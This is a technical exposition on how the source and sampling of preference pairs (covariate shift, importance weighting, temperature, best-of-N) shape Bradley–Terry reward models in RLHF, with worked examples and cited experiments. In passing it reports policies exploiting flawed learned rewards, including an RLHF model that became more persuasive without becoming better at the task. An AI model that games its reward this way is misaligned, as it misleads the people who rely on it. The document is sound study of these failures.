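Statisticians call this covariate shift. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, define it as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the distribution of the output given the input stays the same. For a reward model, the input is a prompt with two responses and the output is the rater's choice, so the comparison distribution changes while the preference matrix stays fixed. Similarly, the slope of a straight line fitted to a curve depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

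*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, in large samples, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice if the model is correct, but if the model is misspecified, the best choice weights each observation by how common its input is in the target population relative to the data.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply this to RLHF in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They compare the reward parameters θ°, which minimise the loss on pairs from the initial policy, with θ*, which minimise it on pairs from the current policy. They assume that the reward class does not contain the human reward, so θ° and θ* generally differ once training has changed the policy. More comparisons from the initial policy bring the fit closer to θ°, not to θ*. In the length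 example with β = 10, the slope is 0.31 for θ° and −0.72 for θ*.

To illustrate the problem, Ackermann and colleagues replaced responses with points in a plane, used a true reward with many local peaks, and fitted a reward network with one hidden layer of four units. The network ranked pairs well near the initial policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as training moved the policy away. The policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. To address this, they importance-weight the original comparisons.

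A larger reward model is an alternative to weighting. Sugiyama and colleagues acknowledge the argument that a complex enough model makes weighting unnecessary, but object that very complex models have high variance, so the developer must choose an intermediate size. This is usually done by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out data. Under covariate shift, the held-out data come from the wrong distribution, so the comparison between candidates is biased as well.

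Sun and colleagues prove that if raters obey the Bradley–Terry model and the true reward is a smooth function of the network's input features, the choice probabilities predicted by large networks converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The guaranteed rate is slow when there are many features. Ignoring logarithmic factors and setting one of the theorem's regularity constants to zero, the error bound shrinks as n^(−k/(k+d)) for n comparisons, where k measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With k = 2 and d = 100, halving the bound takes 2^51 times as many comparisons. Real networks may learn much faster than this. The theorem also averages the error over the distribution that produced the comparisons, so it guarantees little about responses that are rare in that distribution.

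### Separating the sources of error

A reward fitted to finite data can differ from the raters' preferences for three reasons. Let r_free be the learned reward when every response has its own score, r_class the learned reward within the developer's reward class, and r̂ the reward fitted to the finite dataset. The loss in excess of the raters' entropy then splits exactly:

L(r̂) − Σ w_ij H(P_ij) = [L(r_free) − Σ w_ij H(P_ij)] + [L(r_class) − L(r_free)] + [L(r̂) − L(r_class)].

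The first bracket is rater misfit, which remains at any model size. The second is class misfit, which shrinks as the reward class grows. The third is estimation error, which shrinks as the data grow and can occur even when the model is correct.

In the running example with equal shares and free scores, rater misfit is 0.049 and class misfit is zero. In the length example with equal shares and a linear reward, rater misfit is zero and class misfit is 0.074. Adding a squared term to the reward reduces that class misfit to zero.

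Estimation error can be small on average but large for a particular response. Suppose the sampling policy produces length 3 once in a thousand draws and the other lengths equally often. Of 10,000 comparisons between different lengths, only about 40 involve length 3. The quadratic model, which is correct, estimates the gap between lengths 2 and 3 with a standard error of about 0.34. The linear model estimates the gap as +0.99 with a standard error of about 0.02, when the true gap is −1. Uncertainty estimates can therefore reveal a shortage of data but not class misfit.

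Several tests can separate the three errors:

- Fitting the same model to more comparisons drawn in the same way reduces estimation error and leaves the two misfits unchanged.
- Enlarging the reward model, with enough data to keep estimation error small, reduces class misfit and leaves rater misfit.
- Collecting many labels on each pair of a triple of responses measures rater misfit without any reward model, because the log-odds around the triple sum to zero when scores fit. In the running example the sum is 2.20, and with 100 labels per pair its standard error is about 0.44. For the earlier population of keen and indifferent raters, the sum is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.39, so 100 labels per pair would only just detect the misfit.

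The test on triples requires a purpose-built dataset, because ordinary reward-model data contain about one comparison per response. An easier check is to train a pairwise model without scores, like that of Munos and colleagues. If it predicts held-out choices better than the largest reward model, the reward model is probably limited by its use of scores. This check assumes both models are large enough and have enough data.

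All these tests measure errors on the comparison distribution, and class misfit can be zero there even when the reward is badly wrong elsewhere. In the length example, the linear model fits perfectly when w = 1. A developer who suspects this problem has to label pairs from the region the policy will move into.

### Low error and a poor policy

The length example also shows that low error on the training distribution does not guarantee a good policy. When length 3 appears once in a thousand draws, the linear model's excess loss with unlimited data is only 0.002, yet its slope is 0.99. A policy that maximises this reward without a penalty produces only length 3 and gets a true reward of 3 instead of 4. Making length 3 rarer brings the excess loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the policy's true reward is still 3.

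Regret is the size of that loss, the true reward of the best policy minus that of the trained one. Ackermann and colleagues cite an earlier paper that also connects overoptimisation with distribution shift, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions: Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025).

If every pair has at least a share w_min of the comparisons, an excess loss of ε means that no pair's KL divergence exceeds ε/w_min. A small enough excess loss therefore guarantees that every score gap is close to its true value. This guarantee is of little use for language models, because most pairs of possible responses have a share of almost zero.

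The KL penalty can help when the data come from the reference policy. If one in a thousand responses has length 3, β must reach about 6.3 before the trained policy produces length 3 as often as length 2. If the comparisons came from another source, length 3 could be rare in the data but common under the reference policy, and the penalty would help much less.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in simulated robots. They used a known true reward to generate 52,326 preferences between robot trajectories, fitted neural networks to those preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss, and trained policies on the learned rewards. For comparison, they also trained policies on the true reward.

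| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from reinforcement learning.

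In most trajectories of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted preferences almost as well as the absolute distance. The network learned the signed distance, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the mouth and then behind the head. A network with two hidden layers can represent an absolute value, so the mistake more likely came from missing data than from a network too simple to fit the preferences. The linear model in the length example would make the same mistake if raters compared only lengths 1 and 2, but no amount of data would correct it completely.

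In other experiments by Tien and colleagues, reward learning failed for different reasons. When they hid from the reward model whether the food was still on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same information missing, succeeded 99.0% of the time. The reward class was too small here because it lacked an input the preferences depended on. In the scratching task, the inputs contained all the necessary information, but more data and larger networks did not help. Adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched successfully greatly improved performance. This failure is hard to classify because a large network may be able to represent the right reward and still not learn it.

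Tien and colleagues also simulated noisy raters, including raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Reward models trained on these raters' preferences had test accuracy at least as high as models trained on noiseless preferences, but they led to much worse policies. The rewards learned from noisy preferences matched the true reward more closely on the training trajectories but less closely on the states that the trained policy visited. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had learned from less data.

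### Measurements on language-model reward models

Response length is known to bias language-model rewards, and the relationship between length and reward is not linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, then fitted a small network to predict each response's score from its length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones and in some cases fell slightly for the longest.

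Common corrections assume that reward is linear in length, for instance by subtracting a constant times the length. In the example with true rewards 3, 4 and 3 and equally common lengths, the linear correlation between length and reward is zero, so a linear correction would remove nothing.

The fitted curve describes the reward model, not what raters want. In the test set, raters chose the longer response in 58% of pairs, so always picking the longer one would give 58% accuracy. Raters may have chosen longer responses partly because they like detail. Zhao and colleagues' correction lowered accuracy on pairs where raters chose the longer response and raised it on the others, and overall accuracy fell slightly. They interpret the fall as the model losing a shortcut, but accuracy alone cannot show whether the model lost a shortcut or stopped capturing a real preference.

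*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained Bradley–Terry reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, rose from 92.0% for the smallest to 95.2% for the largest. The smaller models gave more weight to style, and policies trained on them lost more of their benchmark score when the evaluation controlled for style. The larger models also coped better with responses unlike their training data. The smaller models may have been too simple to fit the preferences (class misfit), but larger models also start with better features from pretraining, which reduces estimation error, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Even with larger reward models, the paper restricted RLHF to prompts from the reward model's own dataset, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused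 it to collapse.

They also report that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always lead to the best one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise finds that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for strong RLHF results, and that it predicts performance better when the reward model only picks the best of N sampled responses. A likely reason is that best-of-N can raise any response's probability by at most a factor of N, while reinforcement learning can raise it much further and so lead the policy to produce responses that the reward model's data barely cover.

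High agreement with raters can also be the wrong target. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an experiment in which RLHF made a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. A reward model that reproduces raters' mistakes can have no misfit, and a larger model would reproduce those mistakes more accurately.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only one policy kept improving on a separate evaluation. The other's average score across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks collapsed. Both judges were generative models, not Bradley–Terry scorers, so this gap between benchmark accuracy and policy quality is not specific to the Bradley–Terry loss.

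## Pairs from the current policy and pairs from other sources

At the start of RLHF, the fine-tuned model writes both responses in each pair, so the comparisons cover what the policy produces. Training then changes the policy. A developer can keep the old comparisons, have raters compare new responses from the current policy, mix the two sets, or pair one model's response with another's. *On-policy* pairs come from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* pairs come from any other source, including the models that generated public datasets. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the same policy, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator and human writers as possible sources of the rejected response, and states that the source determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

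### Comparison distributions for one source and for two

Let μ be the distribution of responses from the initial model and ν that of the current policy. Two independent draws from μ give the pair i and j a share of 2μ_iμ_j, as before. If one response comes from each model, either model may have written i, so the share is

w_ij = μ_iν_j + ν_iμ_j.

In the running example, suppose the initial model produces A, B and C equally often, while the current policy produces them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The table gives the learned rewards, with C's reward set to 0. The pair shares leave out pairs of identical responses, which do not affect the fit.

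| Source of the pairs | w_ij | Shares of A–B, A–C, B–C | Rewards of A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the initial model | 2μ_iμ_j | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.80, 1.16 |
| Both from the current policy | 2ν_iν_j | 92%, 4%, 4% | 1.06, 0.89 |
| Half the pairs from each model | μ_iμ_j + ν_iν_j | 59%, 20%, 20% | 0.95, 0.99 |
| One response from each model | μ_iν_j + ν_iμ_j | 49%, 26%, 26% | 0.90, 1.04 |

The raters are the same in every row, but A ranks first only when the reward is fit to on-policy pairs. The first two rows each use a single source, so the fitted reward ranks all responses by their win rate against that source. With two sources, this is true for only some responses.

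To see which, let s_i = μ_i/(μ_i + ν_i). In a pair with one response from each model, s_i is the chance that the initial model wrote i, and in that case the current policy wrote its opponent. Response i therefore meets opponents from the distribution

h_i = s_i ν + (1 − s_i) μ,

and the first-order condition says that the fit reproduces i's win rate against h_i. Two responses with the same s_i meet the same opponents, so the fit ranks them by their win rate against those opponents. The same argument covers the third row of the table, with μ and ν exchanged in h_i. A and B have equal s_i in the example. C makes up 21% of their opponents in the last row and 15% in the third, above the threshold of 1/8 at which A and B tie, so B leads in both.

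When s_i differs between two responses, their win rates alone do not determine which one scores higher. An extreme case is the earlier design in which raters compared only A with B and B with C, and A scored above B despite a lower win rate. This design arises when one model always writes B and the other writes A or C.

A developer who has responses from both models can restore the win-rate ranking by pooling them in equal numbers and drawing both responses in each pair independently from the pool. The pool is a single source with distribution m = (μ + ν)/2, so the reward ranks all responses by their win rate against m. In the example, A gets a reward of 0.93 and B gets 1.01. Pooling is equivalent to taking equal numbers of pairs from the last two rows of the table, since 2m_im_j is the average of the shares in those rows.

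### What on-policy pairs gain and lose

A reward fitted to on-policy pairs is accurate on the responses that the policy now produces. It predicts that raters choose A over B 54% of the time, close to the true 55%, while the reward fitted to the initial model's pairs predicts 41%. On pairs from the current policy, the on-policy fit's loss exceeds the raters' entropy by 0.007, compared with 0.040 for the initial-model fit. On pairs from the initial model, its excess loss is higher, at 0.065 compared with 0.049.

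By comparing responses from the current policy, the developer loses information on responses that the policy has abandoned. Among 10,000 comparisons of different responses from the initial model, about 6,700 involve C. Among 10,000 from the current policy, about 750 do, and none will if the policy stops producing C. A neural network would then score C by its resemblance to B, of which C is a flawed copy. The learned reward would no longer penalise the flaw, so the policy could return to C.

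Early work on learning from human choices already showed the gain from comparing the current policy's outputs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play video games. They performed poorly when all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, because the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without learning to score. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models and described both collecting all labels beforehand and sampling from the policy during training to refit the reward.

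Labelling during training is expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise: the developer generates one batch of on-policy pairs before direct preference optimisation (DPO) begins or resumes, and mixes them with existing off-policy data. The paper's definition of on-policy includes pairs from a recent checkpoint.

### Importance weighting

A developer can also keep the old comparisons and change how much each one counts. Suppose the data have comparison distribution w and the developer wants the reward that would result from a target distribution w*. Writing ℓ_ij(r) for the average loss on pair i and j,

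Σ w*_ij ℓ_ij(r) = Σ w_ij (w*_ij / w_ij) ℓ_ij(r).

Multiplying each comparison's loss by w*_ij/w_ij therefore gives the target loss on average, without any new labels. When both responses in the data come from μ and the target is pairs from ν, the weight is

ν_iν_j / (μ_iμ_j).

The raters' choice probability is the same in both distributions, so it cancels in the weight. The data must include every pair in the target distribution, because weighting cannot replace missing comparisons.

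The cost is variance. Take the current policy's pairs from the table and let the target be equal shares for the three pairs. Of 10,000 comparisons between different responses, about 9,245 are A–B, and each of these gets a weight of 0.36. The other two pairs have about 377 comparisons each, with a weight of 8.8. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size,

(Σ weights)² / Σ weights²,

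which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give roughly the same precision. Here it is about 1,660, one sixth of the data.

The loss of precision from reweighting depends on which score gap the developer wants to estimate. With 10,000 comparisons spread equally over the three pairs, the standard errors of the A–B and B–C gaps are both about 0.03. Reweighting raises them to about 0.05 and 0.075. The B–C error grows more because that estimate depends on few comparisons with large weights. Reweighting in the opposite direction, from the initial model's pairs to the current policy's, leaves an effective sample size of 39% of the original.

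The problem is much worse for language models because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. If the current policy makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more likely than the initial model did, the ratio for the response is 1.05^100, about 130. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000.

Developers therefore often flatten the weights by raising them to a power η between 0 and 1. This changes the target as well as the variance, because the weighted loss then corresponds to a comparison distribution proportional to w^(1−η) · w*^η. The table shows the result when the data come from the current policy and the full target is equal shares.

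| η | Effective shares of A–B, A–C, B–C | Rewards of A, B | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92%, 4%, 4% | 1.06, 0.89 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71%, 14%, 14% | 1.00, 0.94 | 61% |
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.80, 1.16 | 17% |

With η = 0.5 the sample is nearly four times as large as with full weights, but A still leads B. More data would not remove the difference.

Computing the weights also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it. A developer who generated the pairs has these probabilities, but a public dataset may come from models whose probabilities are unavailable. The sources can also overlap poorly. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and compared the dataset's responses with new ones from several initial policies. Every policy tended to give higher probability to its own responses than to the dataset's.

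### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues use these weights in a training method called Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. It reuses one set of labelled pairs from the initial policy and runs as follows.

1. Fit a reward model to the pairs in the ordinary way, and train the policy on it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for 100,000 generated responses.
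2. Compute a weight for each original pair from the probabilities of its two responses under the current and the initial policy.
3. Refit the reward model to the same pairs and labels, with the weights.
4. Continue training on the new reward, with the KL penalty now measured from the current policy, and reset the value network (the part of PPO that predicts future reward) and the optimiser.
5. Repeat from step 2.

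The argument for correction is that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited comparisons and training. The ordinary fit approaches θ°, the best fit on the initial pairs, while the policy gradient requires θ*, the best fit on the current pairs. A policy optimal for θ° generally gets a lower reward under θ* than the policy optimal for θ*.

This follows from the definition of an optimum, and the comparison of the two policies uses θ*, which only approximates the human reward. In the running example, training on the initial pairs favours B, while fitting to the current pairs favours A. The argument therefore shows that the two procedures disagree, but not that raters would be better off with A. Ackermann and colleagues add that correcting the reward doesn't guarantee convergence to an optimal policy.

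They also bound the estimation error of the weighted fit. If no weight exceeds W, the bound is W times the bound for an ordinary fit, and it shrinks to zero as the data grow. They point out that language models give every response a positive probability, so the data could in principle contain any pair. In a finite dataset, though, a response with a tiny probability will almost never appear, and if W is in the thousands, the bound is too loose to be very informative.

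To stabilise the weights in the language-model experiments, the paper replaces the denominator of each weight with a mixture of 90% of the initial policy's pair probability and 10% of the current policy's, which caps the weight at 10. It then raises the result to the power η = 0.001, so the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or 1.002. A pair that the current policy produces 10^43 times less often than the initial one still has a weight of about 0.91, so the weighted fit is close to an unweighted one. The paper describes this η as approximately giving a geometric mean of the token-by-token ratios, but for a response of 106 tokens that would require an η of about 0.009.

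The experiments cover summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of human raters, labels 278,496 pairs and measures how often the final policy's response beats a reference response. The corrected method in the table uses three successive reward models.

| Policy and task | Win rate, standard method | Win rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
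| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The standard method is PPO except for the 6.9B policy, where both runs use a related algorithm, GRPO. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the corrected method. The other rows have one seed each. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the stand-in rater, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In the only timed comparison, the correction raised the running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

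An ablation with Pythia 1B and one seed suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from the weights. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Measuring the KL penalty from the most recent policy, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. The penalty therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points, and the refitted rewards for about 4. In a separate test, increasing η from 0.001 to 0.03 did not help consistently. The ablation has no run that refits the reward without weights, and a new reward model might help only because its errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit.

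The labels also limit what these experiments can show about misspecification. The stand-in rater gives each response one score and always chooses the response with the higher score. A model with a free score for each response could match these choices as closely as desired, so there is no rater misfit, and any benefit must come from a reward class that is too small or from estimation error. Ackermann and colleagues' experiment with points in a plane is cleaner evidence for weighting itself, because it used the full weights and a reward network too small to represent the true reward. Refitting restored the network's accuracy near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three rounds.

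They also examine weighted preference optimisation, a version of DPO that weights each pair by its probability under the current policy but does not divide by its probability under the source. These weights are correct only if the source is uniform, so they would be correct for the running example's initial model but not for pairs drawn 49%, 49% and 2%. In Ackermann and colleagues' comparison, this method beat plain DPO in three of six settings.

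### Using a known reference policy to reduce variance

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, use the source's distribution to estimate the learned reward more precisely. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation, keeps the initial policy's pairs as the target, so the reward being estimated stays the same.

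The method first trains an auxiliary model that predicts choices without the restriction to scores, or with a larger reward model. For any pair, this model gives an expected loss ℓ̂. The new objective is

average over labelled pairs of (ℓ − ℓ̂) + average over fresh, unlabelled pairs of ℓ̂,

where the fresh pairs come from the same reference policy as the labelled ones. With that policy known, the two ℓ̂ terms cancel on average, even if the auxiliary model is wrong. The minimiser with unlimited data is therefore unchanged.

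A dataset happens to contain somewhat too many of some pairs and too few of others. When the model is misspecified, each pair shifts the scores in its own direction on average, so these imbalances add noise. Averaging over many fresh pairs lowers the variance by removing that noise, but the randomness of the raters' choices remains. If the model is correct, no pair shifts the scores on average, and the method has no advantage in large samples.

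In the running example with equal shares, a perfect auxiliary model would cut the variance of the estimated gap between A and B by about 8%, as much as collecting about 9% more labels would. B's lead would still converge to 0.36. Ye and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies. Their method loses as much reward to misspecification as the standard one does, and it reduces only the loss due to variance.

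On Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, their method's responses were preferred to the baselines' 77–81% of the time. If their theorems apply to that experiment, the gain comes from using limited data more efficiently, and both methods would approach the same reward as the number of labels grew.

### Experiments that vary the source

Several recent experiments hold the training algorithm fixed and vary where the pairs come from. Most use DPO, which does not fit a separate reward, so they measure the quality of the trained policy.

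In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) started from two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Their off-policy pairs were the two responses to each prompt in UltraFeedback, which come from various models. Their "on-policy" pairs came from the initial model, not from the policy as training changed it. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both kinds. Each method was trained on the same number of pairs, and the mixture took half from each source. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by a language model.

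| Training pairs | Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Off-policy | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| On-policy | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half from each source | 20.6% | 29.4% |

The two sources did about equally well overall, but results differed by task. For Llama, on-policy pairs were better by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, while off-policy pairs were better by 2.9 in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi note that people often disagree about the last two tasks.

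Differences in coverage explain this result better than misspecification does. Disagreement among raters is what breaks the Bradley–Terry model, but a single reward model supplied all the labels, with one score per response, so the labels contained no disagreement. A collection of models produces a wider range of stories than one model does, while a model learning mathematics may gain more from comparisons that involve its own mistakes.

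Data quality also explains part of the mixture's advantage. When Li and Khashabi tried to get equally varied responses from Llama alone, by prompting for variety or raising the sampling temperature, the policy did worse than with the mixture. The average reward of the generated responses was between −9.4 and −10.8, against −3.4 for the mixture. Keeping only the 40% of off-policy pairs with the highest total reward improved the mixture further. A smaller difference is that the on-policy pairs were more extreme when N was above two, because they consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of N responses, while UltraFeedback supplied only two.

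*InCo-DPO* (2025) found that the better source depends on the starting model. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, pairs from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had much higher rewards than the model's own pairs and gave better results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which were already instruction-tuned, the stronger model's pairs gave worse results than their own. *InCo-DPO* attributes this to distribution shift outweighing the benefit of better responses.

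*AIR* (2025) tested pairs with one response from each source. For each instruction, it took four responses from Tulu 3 and four from external models, and trained on four pairs. Pairing a Tulu response with each external response beat pairs of external responses by 1.38 points and pairs of Tulu responses by 2.56, on average across benchmarks. *AIR* matched the margins between chosen and rejected responses across strategies, so the advantage does not come from easier comparisons. However, the responses can still differ in quality, because two external responses can have the same margin as two Tulu responses when both external ones are much better.

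Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that methods trained on pairs, such as DPO, can widen the gap between two responses' probabilities while lowering both, and that the lost probability may go to responses outside the data. A source can therefore produce a worse policy even if its pairs imply an accurate reward. To test for misspecification, one would fit explicit reward models to growing numbers of human comparisons from each source and see whether their scores for the same responses converge. If a stable difference remains with larger datasets and larger models, coverage and noise cannot account for it.

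## Sampling temperature and best-of-N selection

Even when one model writes every response, the developer decides how to sample the responses and which ones to pair. Both decisions change the comparison distribution, and therefore the learned reward when the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified.

A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T before this conversion, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, lower values shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and a temperature near zero almost always picks the most likely token.

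### Temperature in the running example

Suppose that at T = 1 the base policy produces A, B and C with shares of 40%, 40% and 20%, and treat the whole response as a single draw. At temperature T, C's share is

μ_C = 1/(1 + 2 · 2^(1/T)).

The win-rate result implies that A has the higher learned reward when μ_C is below 1/8. This happens when 2^(1/T) exceeds 3.5, meaning T is below about 0.55, and the order switches above that temperature. The table sets C's reward to 0.

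| T | Shares of A, B, C | Rewards of A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37%, 37%, 26% | 0.86, 1.09 |
| 1 | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.91, 1.03 |
| 0.55 | 43.8%, 43.8%, 12.4% | 0.97, 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 44.4%, 44.4%, 11.1% | 0.98, 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 48.5%, 48.5%, 3.0% | 1.05, 0.89 |

Lowering the temperature helps A here because C is the least likely response. If C were the most likely, a lower temperature would make it more common and help B.

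Real models apply the temperature to each token, which can change the result. Suppose the first token decides between a blunt opening, which leads to A (40%), and a courteous one (60%), and a later token decides whether a courteous response becomes B (two times in three) or C. The shares of A, B and C at T = 1 are still 40%, 40% and 20%. At T = 0.5, the blunt opening falls to 31%, and a courteous response becomes B 80% of the time. The shares are then 31%, 55% and 14%. B still leads in the fitted reward, and the order switches only at T of about 0.45. A also becomes rarer as the temperature falls, even though it tied with B as the most likely response at T = 1.

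Many pipelines add top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In the single-draw version of the example, a top-p of 0.95 removes C once T falls below about 0.31, so raters never see it.

### Temperatures in published pipelines

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a pipeline that samples completions at temperature 0.7 during training and 0.25 during testing. In the running example, C makes up 16% of draws at 0.7 and 3% at 0.25. A reward fitted to the training draws would therefore rank B first, and one fitted to the test draws would rank A first.

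The closest experimental evidence comes from *InCo-DPO*, which varied the temperature used to sample preference data around a default of 0.6. Raising the temperature barely changed the average reward of the responses but widened the gap between the chosen and rejected ones. Temperatures that were too low made the two responses so similar that the policy underfitted, while temperatures that were too high made the responses less typical of the policy. These results concern a DPO policy, not the scores that a reward model would learn.

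Other work varies or fixes the temperature only at evaluation. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sampled from trained policies at several temperatures and found that reward was highest at 0.7 and considerably lower at 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models by having them pick the best of eight responses sampled at temperature 0.8.

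No published study appears to change only the temperature used to sample the preference data and compare the resulting reward models, so the size of the effect that Munos and colleagues prove is unknown for real reward models. A developer could measure it by sampling one model at several temperatures, having the same raters label every set, fitting a reward model to each set, and comparing the scores these models give the same responses.

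### The reward that best-of-N data imply

In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N responses, a rater picks the best as the chosen response, and one of the others becomes the rejected response. With N = 2, this is an ordinary comparison.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what the Bradley–Terry fit learns from such data. They assume that every choice follows a single latent reward r*, without noise or ties. Let P_base be the distribution from which the N responses come, which is the sampling policy μ. Let F(y) be y's quantile, the probability that a draw from P_base has a latent reward no higher than y's, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that its reward is strictly lower. Response y is the best of N when all N draws are at or below y but not all are below it, so

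P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Suppose that the rejected response is a fresh draw from P_base instead of one of the N. The chosen and rejected responses are then independent, so by the earlier framework of Pukdee and colleagues the fit is exact and the score is

r(y) = log(P_BoN(y)/P_base(y)),

up to a constant. Because P_base(y) = F(y) − F⁻(y), the ratio simplifies to a sum of N terms:

P_BoN/P_base = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2)F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1).

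Every term either rises with the latent reward or, at the very bottom of the ranking, stays at zero, and the first always rises. The learned reward therefore ranks responses exactly as r* does. When each response has only a tiny share of the draws, F⁻ is almost equal to F and every term is close to F^(N−1). The score is then

r(y) ≈ (N − 1) · log F(y),

again up to a constant. With N = 4, the gap between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 3 · log(0.9/0.5), or about 1.76.

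This gap implies that raters choose the better response 85% of the time, although every rater would choose it every time. The two differ because nobody compares the chosen response with the fresh draw. Sometimes the median response is the best of its four but the fresh draw is better, and the data still record the median response as preferred.

The latent reward affects the score only through the ranking. For a given ranking, the score gap between two responses depends on N and the base distribution, regardless of how much better one response is. Temperature changes the base distribution. If a higher temperature made half of all draws worse than both responses, their quantiles would move from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.75, and the gap would shrink to 0.71.

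The choice of N also affects the policy trained on the reward. When the reference policy is P_base and β = 1, the KL-regularised policy is proportional to P_base · P_BoN/P_base, which is exactly the best-of-N distribution. For other values of β, when each individual response has low probability, the policy matches a best-of-M distribution with M = β(N − 1) + 1. With β = 2, raising N from 4 to 16 raises M from 7 to 31. Raising N while keeping β fixed therefore also moves the policy further from P_base.

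If the rejected response is instead the worst of N fresh draws, the score becomes log(P_BoN/P_WoN), where P_WoN is the distribution of the worst of N. For rare responses, this is approximately (N − 1) · log(F/(1 − F)). Responses have the same ranking under both designs, but the gaps between their scores differ, as in these examples for N = 4.

| Percentiles compared | Rejected response is a fresh draw | Rejected response is the worst of four fresh draws |
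|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 4.83 | 6.59 |
| 90th and 50th | 1.76 | 6.59 |
| 99th and 90th | 0.29 | 7.19 |

When the rejected response is a fresh draw, the reward gives poor responses widely spaced scores but hardly distinguishes the best ones. When it is instead the worst of four, the gaps near the top are also large, so a policy trained on that reward concentrates much more on the few highest-ranked responses.

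### Rejected responses from the same pool

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same N draws, either picking one of the remaining responses at random (best-versus-random) or taking the worst (best-versus-worst). If the latent reward is noiseless, the chosen response is always the better of the two, so every pair in the data has a preference probability of exactly 1. Finite Bradley–Terry scores always give a probability below 1, so the loss has no minimum when the scores are unrestricted.

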